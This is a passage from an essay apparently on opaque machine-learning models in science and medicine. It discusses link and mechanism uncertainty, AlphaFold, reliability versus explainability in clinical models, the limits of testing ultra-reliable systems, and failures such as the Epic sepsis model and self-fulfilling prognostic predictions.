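Michael Tamir and Elay Shech raise a related problem by comparing a network to a map. Some of the network's details may matter no more than the colour of the ink, but others are more like the map's layout, and a subway map that connects the wrong stations will mislead people. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, replies that whether a detail matters depends on what we want to understand. The programming language doesn't matter to someone studying skin cancer, but it may matter to someone studying why the software fails in use.

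She also grants that the weight a network gives to different features can matter for how to reduce link uncertainty, and says the central question is which aspects of a model people need to know about in a given case. This brings her fairly close to Räz and Beisbart, but she still disagrees with them about how much knowledge is enough and whether scientists already have it.

Tamir and Shech distinguish a lack of evidence for the link from data that misrepresent what researchers want to study. In Sullivan's example of misrepresentative data, a network that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death classified those with asthma as low risk. The pattern was real, but it was due to the treatment hospitals were already giving these patients. The network's predictions were accurate for patients who received that treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to give it needs to know how they would fare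 without it.

Tamir and Shech also propose that what we understand through a learned model is the relationships among features in its data. On this view, we shouldn't expect the model to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan objects that scientists use relationships in data to learn about something else. The model can suggest an explanation, which other research then supports, without being the explanation itself.

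This reply raises the question of whether the understanding comes from the model or from the other research. In her first paper, Sullivan answers that the model still helps to explain after the evidence is in. She adds that even if it were only a temporary tool, nobody would have needed to look inside it. The first answer works well for Schelling's model, because a survey of people's preferences wouldn't reveal that mild preferences can produce a sharply divided city. But nobody can follow the corresponding step from features to result in Deep Patient, so she has to rely more on the second answer there.

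### Toy models or summaries of data?

Schelling's board is a toy model, one that leaves out almost everything to isolate a possible cause. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, argues that learned models also work as highly idealised toy models. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, rejects the comparison and says that Sullivan overstates the role of learned models in explanation. Jensen compares learned models to phenomenological models, which, like Kepler's ellipses, describe the data compactly without giving the causes behind them.

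Schelling had no evidence that his mechanism operated in any real city. Deep Patient had the opposite problem, with plenty of evidence but no mechanism. Jensen calls this problem mechanism uncertainty and thinks it is the real obstacle to understanding from learned models.

Suppose a network finds that patients who take sleeping tablets are more likely to be diagnosed with depression a year later. The tablets might cause depression, poor sleep might be an early symptom of it, or doctors might prescribe the tablets to patients who already seem low. As long as doctors keep prescribing as they do now, all three explanations fit the network's predictions equally well. But only the first implies that fewer people would become depressed if doctors stopped prescribing the tablets.

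McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this is normal when a model learns from a large number of indirect measurements. Many incompatible mechanisms then fit the data about equally well, so accurate predictions and a coherent story are not enough to show that anyone has found the right one. In a 2024 talk listed by the University of Oslo, Jensen said that learning about causes still requires scientists to control and change the inputs. Here that would mean a trial in which randomly chosen patients receive no tablets.

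*Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) also compares learned models with phenomenological ones, because people mostly build learned models without using the theory of the field. Wang and Kosinski, for example, used roughly the same method on faces that the melanoma network's developers used on moles.

Sullivan's link uncertainty already covers missing evidence about causes, so her disagreement with Jensen is partly about what to call the problem. But Jensen's term is more useful to someone planning the next study. Testing the sleeping-tablet network on another 100,000 records would make its predictions more trustworthy but would not help decide between the three accounts. Sullivan lists further statistical models, long-term studies and clinical trials as ways to strengthen Deep Patient's link to disease. If Jensen is right, the trials would do the most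 to explain that link.

### Does understanding require more when errors cost more?

In her later paper on inductive risk, the risk of accepting a hypothesis that turns out to be false, Sullivan argues that the evidence we need depends partly on the harm a mistake would do. Misreading a handwritten digit usually does little harm, but a false theory connecting faces with sexual orientation could do a great deal, given widespread discrimination against gay people and the past use of similar theories to justify racism and eugenics. So we need stronger evidence before accepting that Wang and Kosinski's network explains anything about sexual orientation.

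The demand also applies to the data. In a study of racial bias in American police stops, the records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that having a third person judge the driver's race from the driving licence photograph might reduce errors. If the study wrongly found no bias, the government might not make needed changes.

Sullivan also says that higher stakes require more transparency. Researchers need to check more carefully that any account of what a network relies on matches how the network works, and use a more reliable method even if it takes much more computing power. When Wang and Kosinski made saliency maps, they found that their network relied heavily on superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle, although their theory was about the shape of the face. Looking inside the model helped to show that the link was broken, which fits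 Räz and Beisbart's position better than that of Sullivan's first paper.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models (2026)* describes this as a chain of two approximations:

$$f \;\longrightarrow\; h^{*} \;\longrightarrow\; g^{*}$$

In the melanoma case, $f$ is the true relationship between a mole's appearance and cancer, $h^{*}$ is the network trained to approximate it, and $g^{*}$ is an explanation of the network produced by a second method. The network can be a poor approximation of $f$, and the explanation can be a poor approximation of the network. For example, "the mole has an irregular border" may be a good reason to suspect cancer even if the network was responding to the lighting. A doctor would probably find that explanation convincing because she already believes irregular borders are a bad sign, so her agreement is little evidence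 that the explanation is faithful to the network.

It is less clear that the harm a mistake could do affects understanding itself. Suppose researchers learn that a government wants to use their network to identify gay people. Neither the network nor the evidence has changed, so it would be odd to say that the researchers now understand less. It seems better to say that they need more evidence before they claim to understand. Much of what Sullivan writes fits this reading, since she is mainly concerned with when to *accept* that a model explains something. She also says her argument is about explanation and understanding rather than deployment, and allows that some high-stakes uses might need less transparency.

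### Using an opaque model to make discoveries

The philosopher Eamon Duede thinks opacity often doesn't matter in science because scientists can use a network to find a hypothesis and then justify it by ordinary means. He relies on an old distinction, usually credited to Hans Reichenbach, between how people arrive at an idea and how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but the laboratory test gives her colleagues a reason to believe it.

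His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected a connection between some of a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and its accuracy of about 78 per cent convinced them that a relationship existed. They then measured how much each geometric property affected the network's errors. Three stood out, and they used these to guess a formula. They found counterexamples to their first guess, corrected it and proved the corrected version.

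A critic could say that measuring each property's influence was already a way of interpreting the network. Duede replies that the mathematicians could have found the same properties by trying different combinations of inputs, and that the proof doesn't depend on the network. This seems right for knots, because a proof is enough to establish the result. His argument is less helpful to someone who wants to use a network's output directly.

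### What AlphaFold explains about proteins

DeepMind's AlphaFold is a good test because biologists use it in both ways. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the protein-folding problem is how the sequence determines that shape. By 2020 the main public database held about 170,000 structures, most of which researchers had worked out through slow, expensive experiments. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science (2025)* reports that AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million structures by 2024, when its makers shared a Nobel Prize.

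AlphaFold lets a biologist look up the probable shape of a protein that nobody has examined in the laboratory, but it doesn't explain how the chain folds or why its sequence produces that shape. Biochemists have long thought that a protein settles into its most stable shape, which depends on its sequence and surroundings. AlphaFold's designers built some biological knowledge into the system, but according to the 2025 paper, nobody has found a general principle of folding, even with its predictions. This fits Jensen's idea of mechanism uncertainty well, because the predictions are reliable but the process behind them remains unexplained.

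Drug discovery partly fits Duede's account. A team can use other software to design molecules based on a predicted shape, then test the most promising ones in the laboratory. If a molecule works, the test justifies using it, even if part of the predicted shape was wrong.

But *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* points out that most scientists take AlphaFold's predicted shapes at face value, and that their later experiments don't aim to check them. Some critics say the predictions need experimental confirmation, but confirming every one would defeat the purpose of using AlphaFold. A biologist who relies on AlphaFold's prediction to state that a protein has a certain shape is treating the prediction as a finding, which Duede's account doesn't justify.

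The paper argues that such predictions can be scientific knowledge, but only if they derive from a theory or principle that science also knows. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory of its orbit, but someone who knows only that one lottery ticket in a million wins doesn't know that her own will lose. Since no human knows a principle of folding, the paper concludes that science can know something that no human can.

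That conclusion depends on AlphaFold having a principle of folding inside it, and accurate predictions are weak evidence for this. The network in the orbit experiment also predicted very well, but failed to apply Newton's law when the researchers gave it a new problem. It seems simpler to say that AlphaFold's strong record on similar proteins can give a biologist good reason to believe a predicted shape, whether or not the model contains a principle.

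A biologist who wants to understand why a protein has its shape could change one amino acid and run AlphaFold again. If the new prediction is correct, she has learned something about what the shape depends on. She would still need to check the prediction in the laboratory, because AlphaFold's good record on natural proteins doesn't guarantee that it will be right about altered ones.

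## Is reliability a sufficient reason to act on an unexplained recommendation?

A biologist who trusts a wrongly predicted protein shape usually loses some laboratory time, but a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis may harm a patient. The philosopher Alex London nevertheless argued in 2019 that doctors should choose medical models by their proven accuracy, even when nobody can explain the models' results. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications, describes London as the leading figure on one side of the debate about whether such explanations are necessary. It found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

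### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge needs a beam of a certain thickness because they know most of the relevant causes and can calculate their effects. Doctors know much less about the causes of illness, and they often learn that a treatment works long before anyone learns why. London thinks they are right to use it in the meantime.

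London's main examples are aspirin and lithium. He says doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. It was closer to seventy years, since Bayer introduced aspirin in 1899 and the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and swelling. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers still disagree about how it works.

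Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, collect further examples from other writers, including penicillin, paracetamol and the antidepressants called SSRIs. Penicillin is no longer a mystery, because biochemists found in the 1960s that it stops bacteria from building their cell walls properly. Researchers still dispute how paracetamol relieves pain. They know that SSRIs slow the removal of serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, but not why this should relieve depression.

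Aspirin also shows what an explanation can add. Prostaglandins help protect the stomach, and a closely related substance helps blood clot. Vane's discovery therefore explained why aspirin tends to cause stomach bleeding and why it is used against heart attacks. A trial of aspirin for headaches would have revealed little about either.

London also points out that medical explanations are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing more cancer, and dying more often, than those who were not.

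One of his examples was the repeated failure of Alzheimer's drugs that target amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In 2022, after he wrote, a large trial found that lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid, slowed patients' decline by 27 per cent over 18 months. The difference was only 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and some doctors doubt that patients would notice it. The amyloid theory now looks better than it did in 2019, but people had believed it for decades before a trial gave it much support.

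London concludes that when we can't rely on a causal theory, we should rely on careful testing. Choosing a less accurate model means missing more disease, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". But he doesn't think a good accuracy figure is enough. He wants hospitals to use a model only for the decision researchers have tested it on. Before hospitals use it, researchers should check it on several datasets and compare it with existing care in trials that measure how patients fare.

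### What makes a model reliable?

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that we are justified in believing a computer's result if it comes from a process whose results are trustworthy most of the time. This theory, which they call computational reliabilism, would explain why testing can justify belief. They adapted it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, one good cup makes it likely that the next will be good too. An unreliable machine can also make a good cup, but only by luck.

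For Goldman, the process only has to be reliable in fact. Durán and Formanek also expect people to have reasons for thinking that it is, and they describe four sources of such reasons for computer simulations. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies these to medicine. One of its examples is a model that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection.

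Verification checks that a program carries out the calculation its designers intended. For the sepsis model, this might mean checking that it reads heart rates in the right units, and that the hospital's copy gives the same outputs as the version the developers tested. Validation compares a program's results with what happens in the world. The developers could run the model on the records of babies it had not trained on and compare its outputs with which babies later became ill. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert opinion.

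*Robustness analysis* tests whether a result depends on the peculiarities of one model. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of connected populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, so the timing was probably not an accident of either design. Developers of the sepsis model could train several different networks and see whether they flag the same babies. But if the networks all learned from the same hospital records, they could make the same mistake.

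The developers could point to a history of successes and failures, showing that their methods have worked on similar problems and that they have avoided known mistakes. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) gives the example of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

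*Expert knowledge.* Specialists in newborn care could choose the measurements the model uses and judge whether its predictions make sense. Durán and Formanek call expertise a rather weak source of reliability for most simulations, because experts can be idiosyncratic. But Durán and Jongsma are most interested in this source, because medicine depends heavily on expert judgement.

### Do the same tests suit learned models?

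Critics in the Journal of Medical Ethics objected that these indicators were meant for simulations. A simulation usually starts from equations written by people, so a programmer can check whether the program solves them correctly. Nobody has equations for sepsis in newborns, and a network trained on records isn't built to solve any.

Durán and Jongsma had already conceded that medical models would require adjusting some indicators and adding others. In their reply, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they say that people can extend the list and rank the indicators on it. For example, they would accept a measure of the model's uncertainty about each output.

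This answers part of the objection, because validation needs only cases where someone knows the right answer, not equations. But an open list of indicators makes it harder to say when a model has passed. If the sepsis model predicts well on old records but specialists find its choice of measurements implausible, somebody has to decide which matters more. Durán now groups the indicators under technical performance, connection to scientific knowledge, and acceptance by the relevant communities. He admits he has not settled how to weigh them when they conflict.

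Durán argues that accuracy alone is not enough. Two computer scientists trained a network to identify criminals from ID photographs, and it scored about 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán calls it unreliable because nothing in the study of crime supports judging from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. This objection doesn't require looking inside the network, since photographs are its only input.

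Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that Durán and Jongsma say computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later in the same article call transparency necessary for establishing reliability. In their response, Durán and Jongsma repeat the first claim and don't explain the second.

Their main complaint about transparency is that it moves the problem elsewhere. A saliency map of a scan comes from a second algorithm, so the doctor needs a reason to trust that one too. This complaint is fair for explanations that a second program produces, but not for a model simple enough to read directly. Computational reliabilism also has a regress. Durán and Formanek require the methods that establish reliability to be reliable themselves, and they say they cannot answer the question of where this chain ends.

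### From a justified belief to a treatment

Suppose the sepsis model estimates a baby's risk at 15 per cent, and the doctors have good reason to believe the estimate. For the baby's safety, some would start antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma use a case like this to argue that a justified belief is necessary for acting but doesn't settle what to do.

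A simple calculation shows what the doctors disagree about. Let $p$ be the risk of sepsis, $B$ the benefit of early treatment to a baby who would otherwise become ill, and $H$ the harm of giving antibiotics to a baby who doesn't need them. Treating early is better when

$$pB > (1-p)H$$

A doctor who thinks the benefit of treatment is ten times the harm should treat any baby whose risk is above about 9 per cent, while one who thinks it is only three times the harm should treat only above 25 per cent. At a risk of 15 per cent they will act differently, and explaining how the model arrived at that figure wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

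Véliz and colleagues accept the distinction between belief and action but doubt that it holds for models. A model that recommends chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If nobody can see that judgement, the patient can't object to it. Durán and Jongsma, who think the threat to patients' autonomy comes from a lack of choice, not from opacity, had suggested that models rank several suitable treatments, with information about their risks and side effects, so that doctors and patients can choose.

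A list of treatments would help if it included the one the patient would want. But a model that learned from past prescriptions might leave out treatments that doctors rarely offered, and the doctor and patient might not notice. Its designers can state what they trained it to optimise, as the designers of ACAS X can state the penalties they chose, but they would find it harder to say what values it learned from the records.

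Reliability also doesn't measure how serious errors are. Imagine two sepsis models that are each wrong about ten babies in every thousand. One causes ten unnecessary courses of antibiotics, and the other misses ten infections. They are equally reliable if we only count errors, but doctors would not regard them as equally good. Durán, crediting Humphreys, acknowledges that a process can make very few errors and still be unacceptable because those few are serious.

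### Can a less accurate model do more good?

Hatherley and colleagues reverse London's charge, arguing that preferring accurate but opaque models may itself lead to deaths. Doctors have to interpret a model's output and act on it, and they may do this better with a model they understand.

For example, suppose that doctors would miss 100 cancers without help, and that an opaque model detects 95 of them while an interpretable model detects 90. If doctors act on 80 per cent of the opaque model's warnings, they catch 76 cancers. If they act on 95 per cent of the interpretable model's warnings, they catch about 86. They would catch more with the opaque model only if they acted on more than 90 per cent of its warnings.

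These figures are invented, but there is some evidence for the behaviour behind them. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform consistently well. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find the algorithm opaque.

London could reply that a hospital should train its doctors to use the better model. Hatherley and colleagues answer that designers have a reason to accommodate the doctors' preference when it is widespread, even if it is a prejudice, because nobody benefits from a model that doctors ignore. That is sensible advice to a designer, but it doesn't show that doctors should keep the preference. Véliz and colleagues also warn that doctors may trust a model too much. They suggest that transparency might offer some protection, but experiments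 would need to test this.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. London objects to choosing a less accurate model without concrete assurance that other benefits will make up for the risk. Hatherley and colleagues object to always putting accuracy first but accept that opaque models could do patients a lot of good. Evidence that patients did better with an interpretable model should satisfy both.

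They disagree about what to do when that evidence is missing. London's preference for the more accurate model seems right when the output leads to a fixed next step, such as referring everyone above a certain score to a specialist. It is less convincing when a doctor has to combine the output with a lot of other information, because she can more easily misread it.

The choice between accuracy and interpretability may also arise less often than London assumes. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models can perform about as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as medical data often do. Interpretable models also help people notice problems in the data and improve the next version. Rudin would allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions only after someone has shown that no interpretable model can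 match them.

The review of 34 publications replies that requiring explainability can never raise the best performance available. If $M$ is the set of all possible models, $E$ the set of explainable ones, and $A(f)$ the performance of model $f$, then

$$\max_{f \in E} A(f) \le \max_{f \in M} A(f)$$

This is true because every explainable model is also in the larger set. But developers have limited data and time, so they choose the best model they can find rather than the best in either set. They may find a better one if they can see what is going wrong. Rudin can therefore accept the inequality and still be right about what developers should do.

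### How far does the comparison with drugs hold?

Aspirin blocks prostaglandins whether or not the doctor understands it, but a prediction has no effect until somebody acts on it. Researchers usually test a new drug by giving it to randomly chosen patients and comparing their outcomes with those of other patients. Developers of medical models, by contrast, often test only whether the model gives the right answers on past records.

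A model can pass that test without helping anyone. It might detect a cancer earlier when no treatment would change its course, or find tumours that would never have caused harm. Véliz and colleagues point out that unnecessary surgery on such tumours is hard to identify, because a patient who recovers from it looks like a success. Years of apparently good results could therefore make a harmful model seem reliable. They think only randomised trials can expose the problem.

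Even a trial's results can go out of date. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly learns that patients near a toxic factory are more likely to have a severe cancer. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model may still overestimate the danger for people who live there. A trial held while the factory was open would not have revealed this. Durán's view allows for a model to become unreliable if failures continue over time, but someone has to recognise them as failures, so the hospital would have to keep testing the model.

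Véliz and colleagues also distinguish aspirin from many algorithms because its mechanism stays the same, while the algorithms change as they receive new data. This difference seems less important, because a hospital can require another test before a model is changed. Drugs can lose their effect too, as penicillin has against many bacteria that evolved resistance. A more important difference is that people design models. Nobody could have asked Bayer for an equally effective aspirin with a mechanism that was easier to understand, but a hospital can ask developers whether a simpler model would work as well.

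Suppose hospitals tested the sepsis model in a randomised trial, as researchers have done with some other medical systems, and fewer babies died in the group whose doctors used it. The trial would have measured the combined effect of the model and the staff, including the warnings they ignored or wrongly followed. The comparison with lithium would then be fair. A hospital with similar patients and staff would have a good reason to use the model without knowing why it works. Anyone who still preferred an interpretable model would need evidence that babies did at least as well with it.

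The trial would support using the model in general, but it wouldn't show that every warning deserved action. If a nurse sees that a baby's heart monitor has come loose, she has a good reason to doubt the next warning. Durán and Jongsma say that physicians should at least understand the input data and its quality, which would cover this case. They also want physicians to judge whether the output is reasonable. This requirement is harder to apply well, because a model is most useful when it detects something the doctor has missed. A doctor who acted only on warnings she already found reasonable could lose much of the benefit shown in the trial.

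## How much can testing show, and how do good test results mislead?

A hospital can run a trial of a sepsis model because infections are common enough to count. Equipment failures that could destroy an airliner are harder to test for. Aviation authorities want them to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and a system can pass a very long test without coming close to showing that it meets this standard.

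### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a system gets through $n$ independent trials without failing, and its chance of failing in any one trial is an unknown number $p$. The chance of a clean record is then $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of $p$ that would make a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

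$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Project Bluebird's air traffic agent let two aircraft get too close once in 100 test runs. Even if it had never done so, its true failure rate could still have been as high as about 3 per cent, by what statisticians call the rule of three.

For a target of one failure in $10^9$ hours, we can treat each hour as a trial. The rule then requires about $3 \times 10^9$ hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Ten thousand aircraft could fly those hours in 34 years, but they would be carrying an unproven system the whole time.

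In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in $10^9$ ten-hour flights (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. They applied this method to six programs from an earlier experiment. Finding just the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

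The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together about three times in $10^{12}$ runs. But when researchers tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

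In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion of a system should expect after watching it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. With a standard way of representing ignorance, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about one chance in a thousand of running another million. Someone who wants to be confident of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test has to be nearly confident of it before the test.

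That prior confidence could come from the developers' record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After nine successes in nine projects, the chance that the next one will fail is therefore one in eleven. Each change to the costs in ACAS X produced a new table, and the success of one table is only indirect evidence about the next.

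### What simulation changes

Simulation removes most of the waiting. At the top speed of Project Bluebird's simulator, 200 times real time, 10,000 computers could simulate three billion hours in about two months. Engineers who test collision avoidance can also skip the uneventful hours. They simulate only encounters between aircraft and multiply the failure rate per encounter by how often encounters happen.

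The result then depends on whether the simulated encounters resemble real ones and occur in the same proportions. It also depends on the simulated pilots, who may respond more predictably than real pilots. If one real encounter in a million involves a sensor fault that the simulator leaves out, running more simulated encounters will not reveal it.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that fast computers have made very long tests feasible, but add that the test equipment then becomes a source of doubt, including the program that decides whether each result was correct. They say the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it, and deny other writers' claim that they had set a numerical limit.

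Because a mistake in the simulated traffic affects both ACAS X and TCAS, the finding that ACAS X leaves less than half as much collision risk as TCAS is easier to believe than the exact risk estimated for either system. But the team repeatedly adjusted ACAS X's penalties in response to such simulations, so part of its advantage may come from being tuned to them. Replaying recorded encounters was a useful check on this.

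Most medical models are wrong far more often than once in a billion cases, so a few thousand patients are enough to measure their error rate. It is harder to work out what a good score means.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, American researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the work. A neural network had the best score, 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. This score, the AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives, so guessing scores 0.5.

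Another program learned readable rules from the same records. One rule was the misleading pattern in Sullivan's example, that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern arose because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. Nobody could read the network, but it had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected the error about asthma, but they worried that the network contained other errors they didn't know about, so they chose logistic regression.

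Testing the network on more patients would not have exposed the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die without it. A model that puts their risk at 5 per cent will be right about every new group that gets intensive care. If a hospital relies on the model to send them home, the prediction will be wrong, because 20 per cent of them will die.

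By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had built a readable model that was about as accurate as the best alternatives they tried. It also treated asthma as protective, but the effect was a separate term that doctors could see and remove. Such a model makes this kind of error easier to find, although somebody still has to know enough medicine to recognise it.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and got similar results, with an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources. On images from other hospitals, the AUC fell to between 0.7 and 0.8.

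The way researchers assembled the images explains much of this. Often, the images of infected patients came from a public collection assembled during the pandemic, while the other images came from an American archive that predated it. Any consistent difference between the two collections would help a network give the right answer. Saliency maps often highlighted text markers near the edge of the image, which have nothing to do with the lungs.

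Such networks are no longer needed to diagnose COVID-19, but the same mistake can happen with any disease. Researchers now put more weight on testing at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues warn that even this may not be enough, because the same shortcut can work at different hospitals. For example, if they all use portable machines to X-ray their sickest patients, a network that recognises portable machines will do well at every hospital.

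### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

Even a model that uses no obvious shortcut can perform poorly under distribution shift, when the cases it meets in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. According to *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), differences in patients, practices and data quality limit how well sepsis models transfer between hospitals.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic records to American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) compares Epic's own results, an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites, with a combined AUC of 0.65 from independent researchers' studies of 922,754 cases.

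The best-known of the independent studies, published in 2021, found an AUC of 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that one reason for such results was the use of antibiotics as a predictor. Like the test orders in Deep Patient's records, a prescription for antibiotics may only reflect what a doctor already suspects.

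Epic has since replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same weights everywhere, while the second, released in 2022, is a collection of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same patients at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and outperformed the old one at every site. Its score fell only slightly when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

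A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. At the University of Michigan, the new model flagged about 17 per cent of patients without sepsis when set to catch 60 per cent of those with it. Among 1,000 patients there, about 41 develop sepsis. The model catches 25 of them and also flags about 163 of the other 959, so only about one flagged patient in eight has sepsis. At the other sites, the figure was between one in five and one in four.

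Even after local training, the model's scores meant different things at different sites. The alert threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new model and more than 100 were still using the old one.

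### Predictions that come true because people act on them

These studies measured how well the model predicted sepsis, which is different from whether patients did better because of it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how a model can harm patients while its score goes up.

In their example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who are predicted to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

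With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the results might look like this:

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, when everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After, when only slow-growing tumours do | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people have died, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. A model can also look worse because it helped patients. If doctors give an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and the prediction will seem less accurate. A hospital that judged its models only by AUC would keep the first model and might scrap the second.

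Calibration gives more warning. A model is calibrated if, among patients it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival, about 40 per cent survive. Here only 20 per cent of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive, so the old prediction of 40 per cent is wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. Their proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature. In that setting, at least, a useful model should lose its calibration.

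But a hospital that sees calibration change can't be sure of the cause, because sicker patients may have started arriving at the same time. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a randomly chosen group of doctors or other carers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other carers' patients.

The preprint also suggests that results like those of the 2021 Epic study might look poor partly because the model was helping. Wong and colleagues' later data make this less likely for the first version. At their sites, that version ran in the background without sending alerts, so it couldn't have prevented the cases it predicted, and its AUC was still as low as 0.65 at one site. But the new version was sending alerts, which may have affected the results for both versions.

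A prediction can prevent doctors from learning what further treatment would have done, even when it doesn't change the outcome. Suppose they withdraw life support because a model predicts death, and the patient would have died anyway. The record seems to confirm the model, but it doesn't show that treatment would have failed. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts such cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction affected how the patient died.

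The problem can grow when developers retrain a model on the outcomes of its own advice. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would help if the records showed which ones they were. It would work best where some doctors had continued treatment even though the model predicted a poor outcome, because what happened to their patients would show whether the prediction was right.

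### Judging a treatment policy from old records

A model's predictions of death can be compared with what happened, but a procedure that recommends treatment is harder to check because the records show only the results of the treatments doctors chose. The best-known such procedure is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018).

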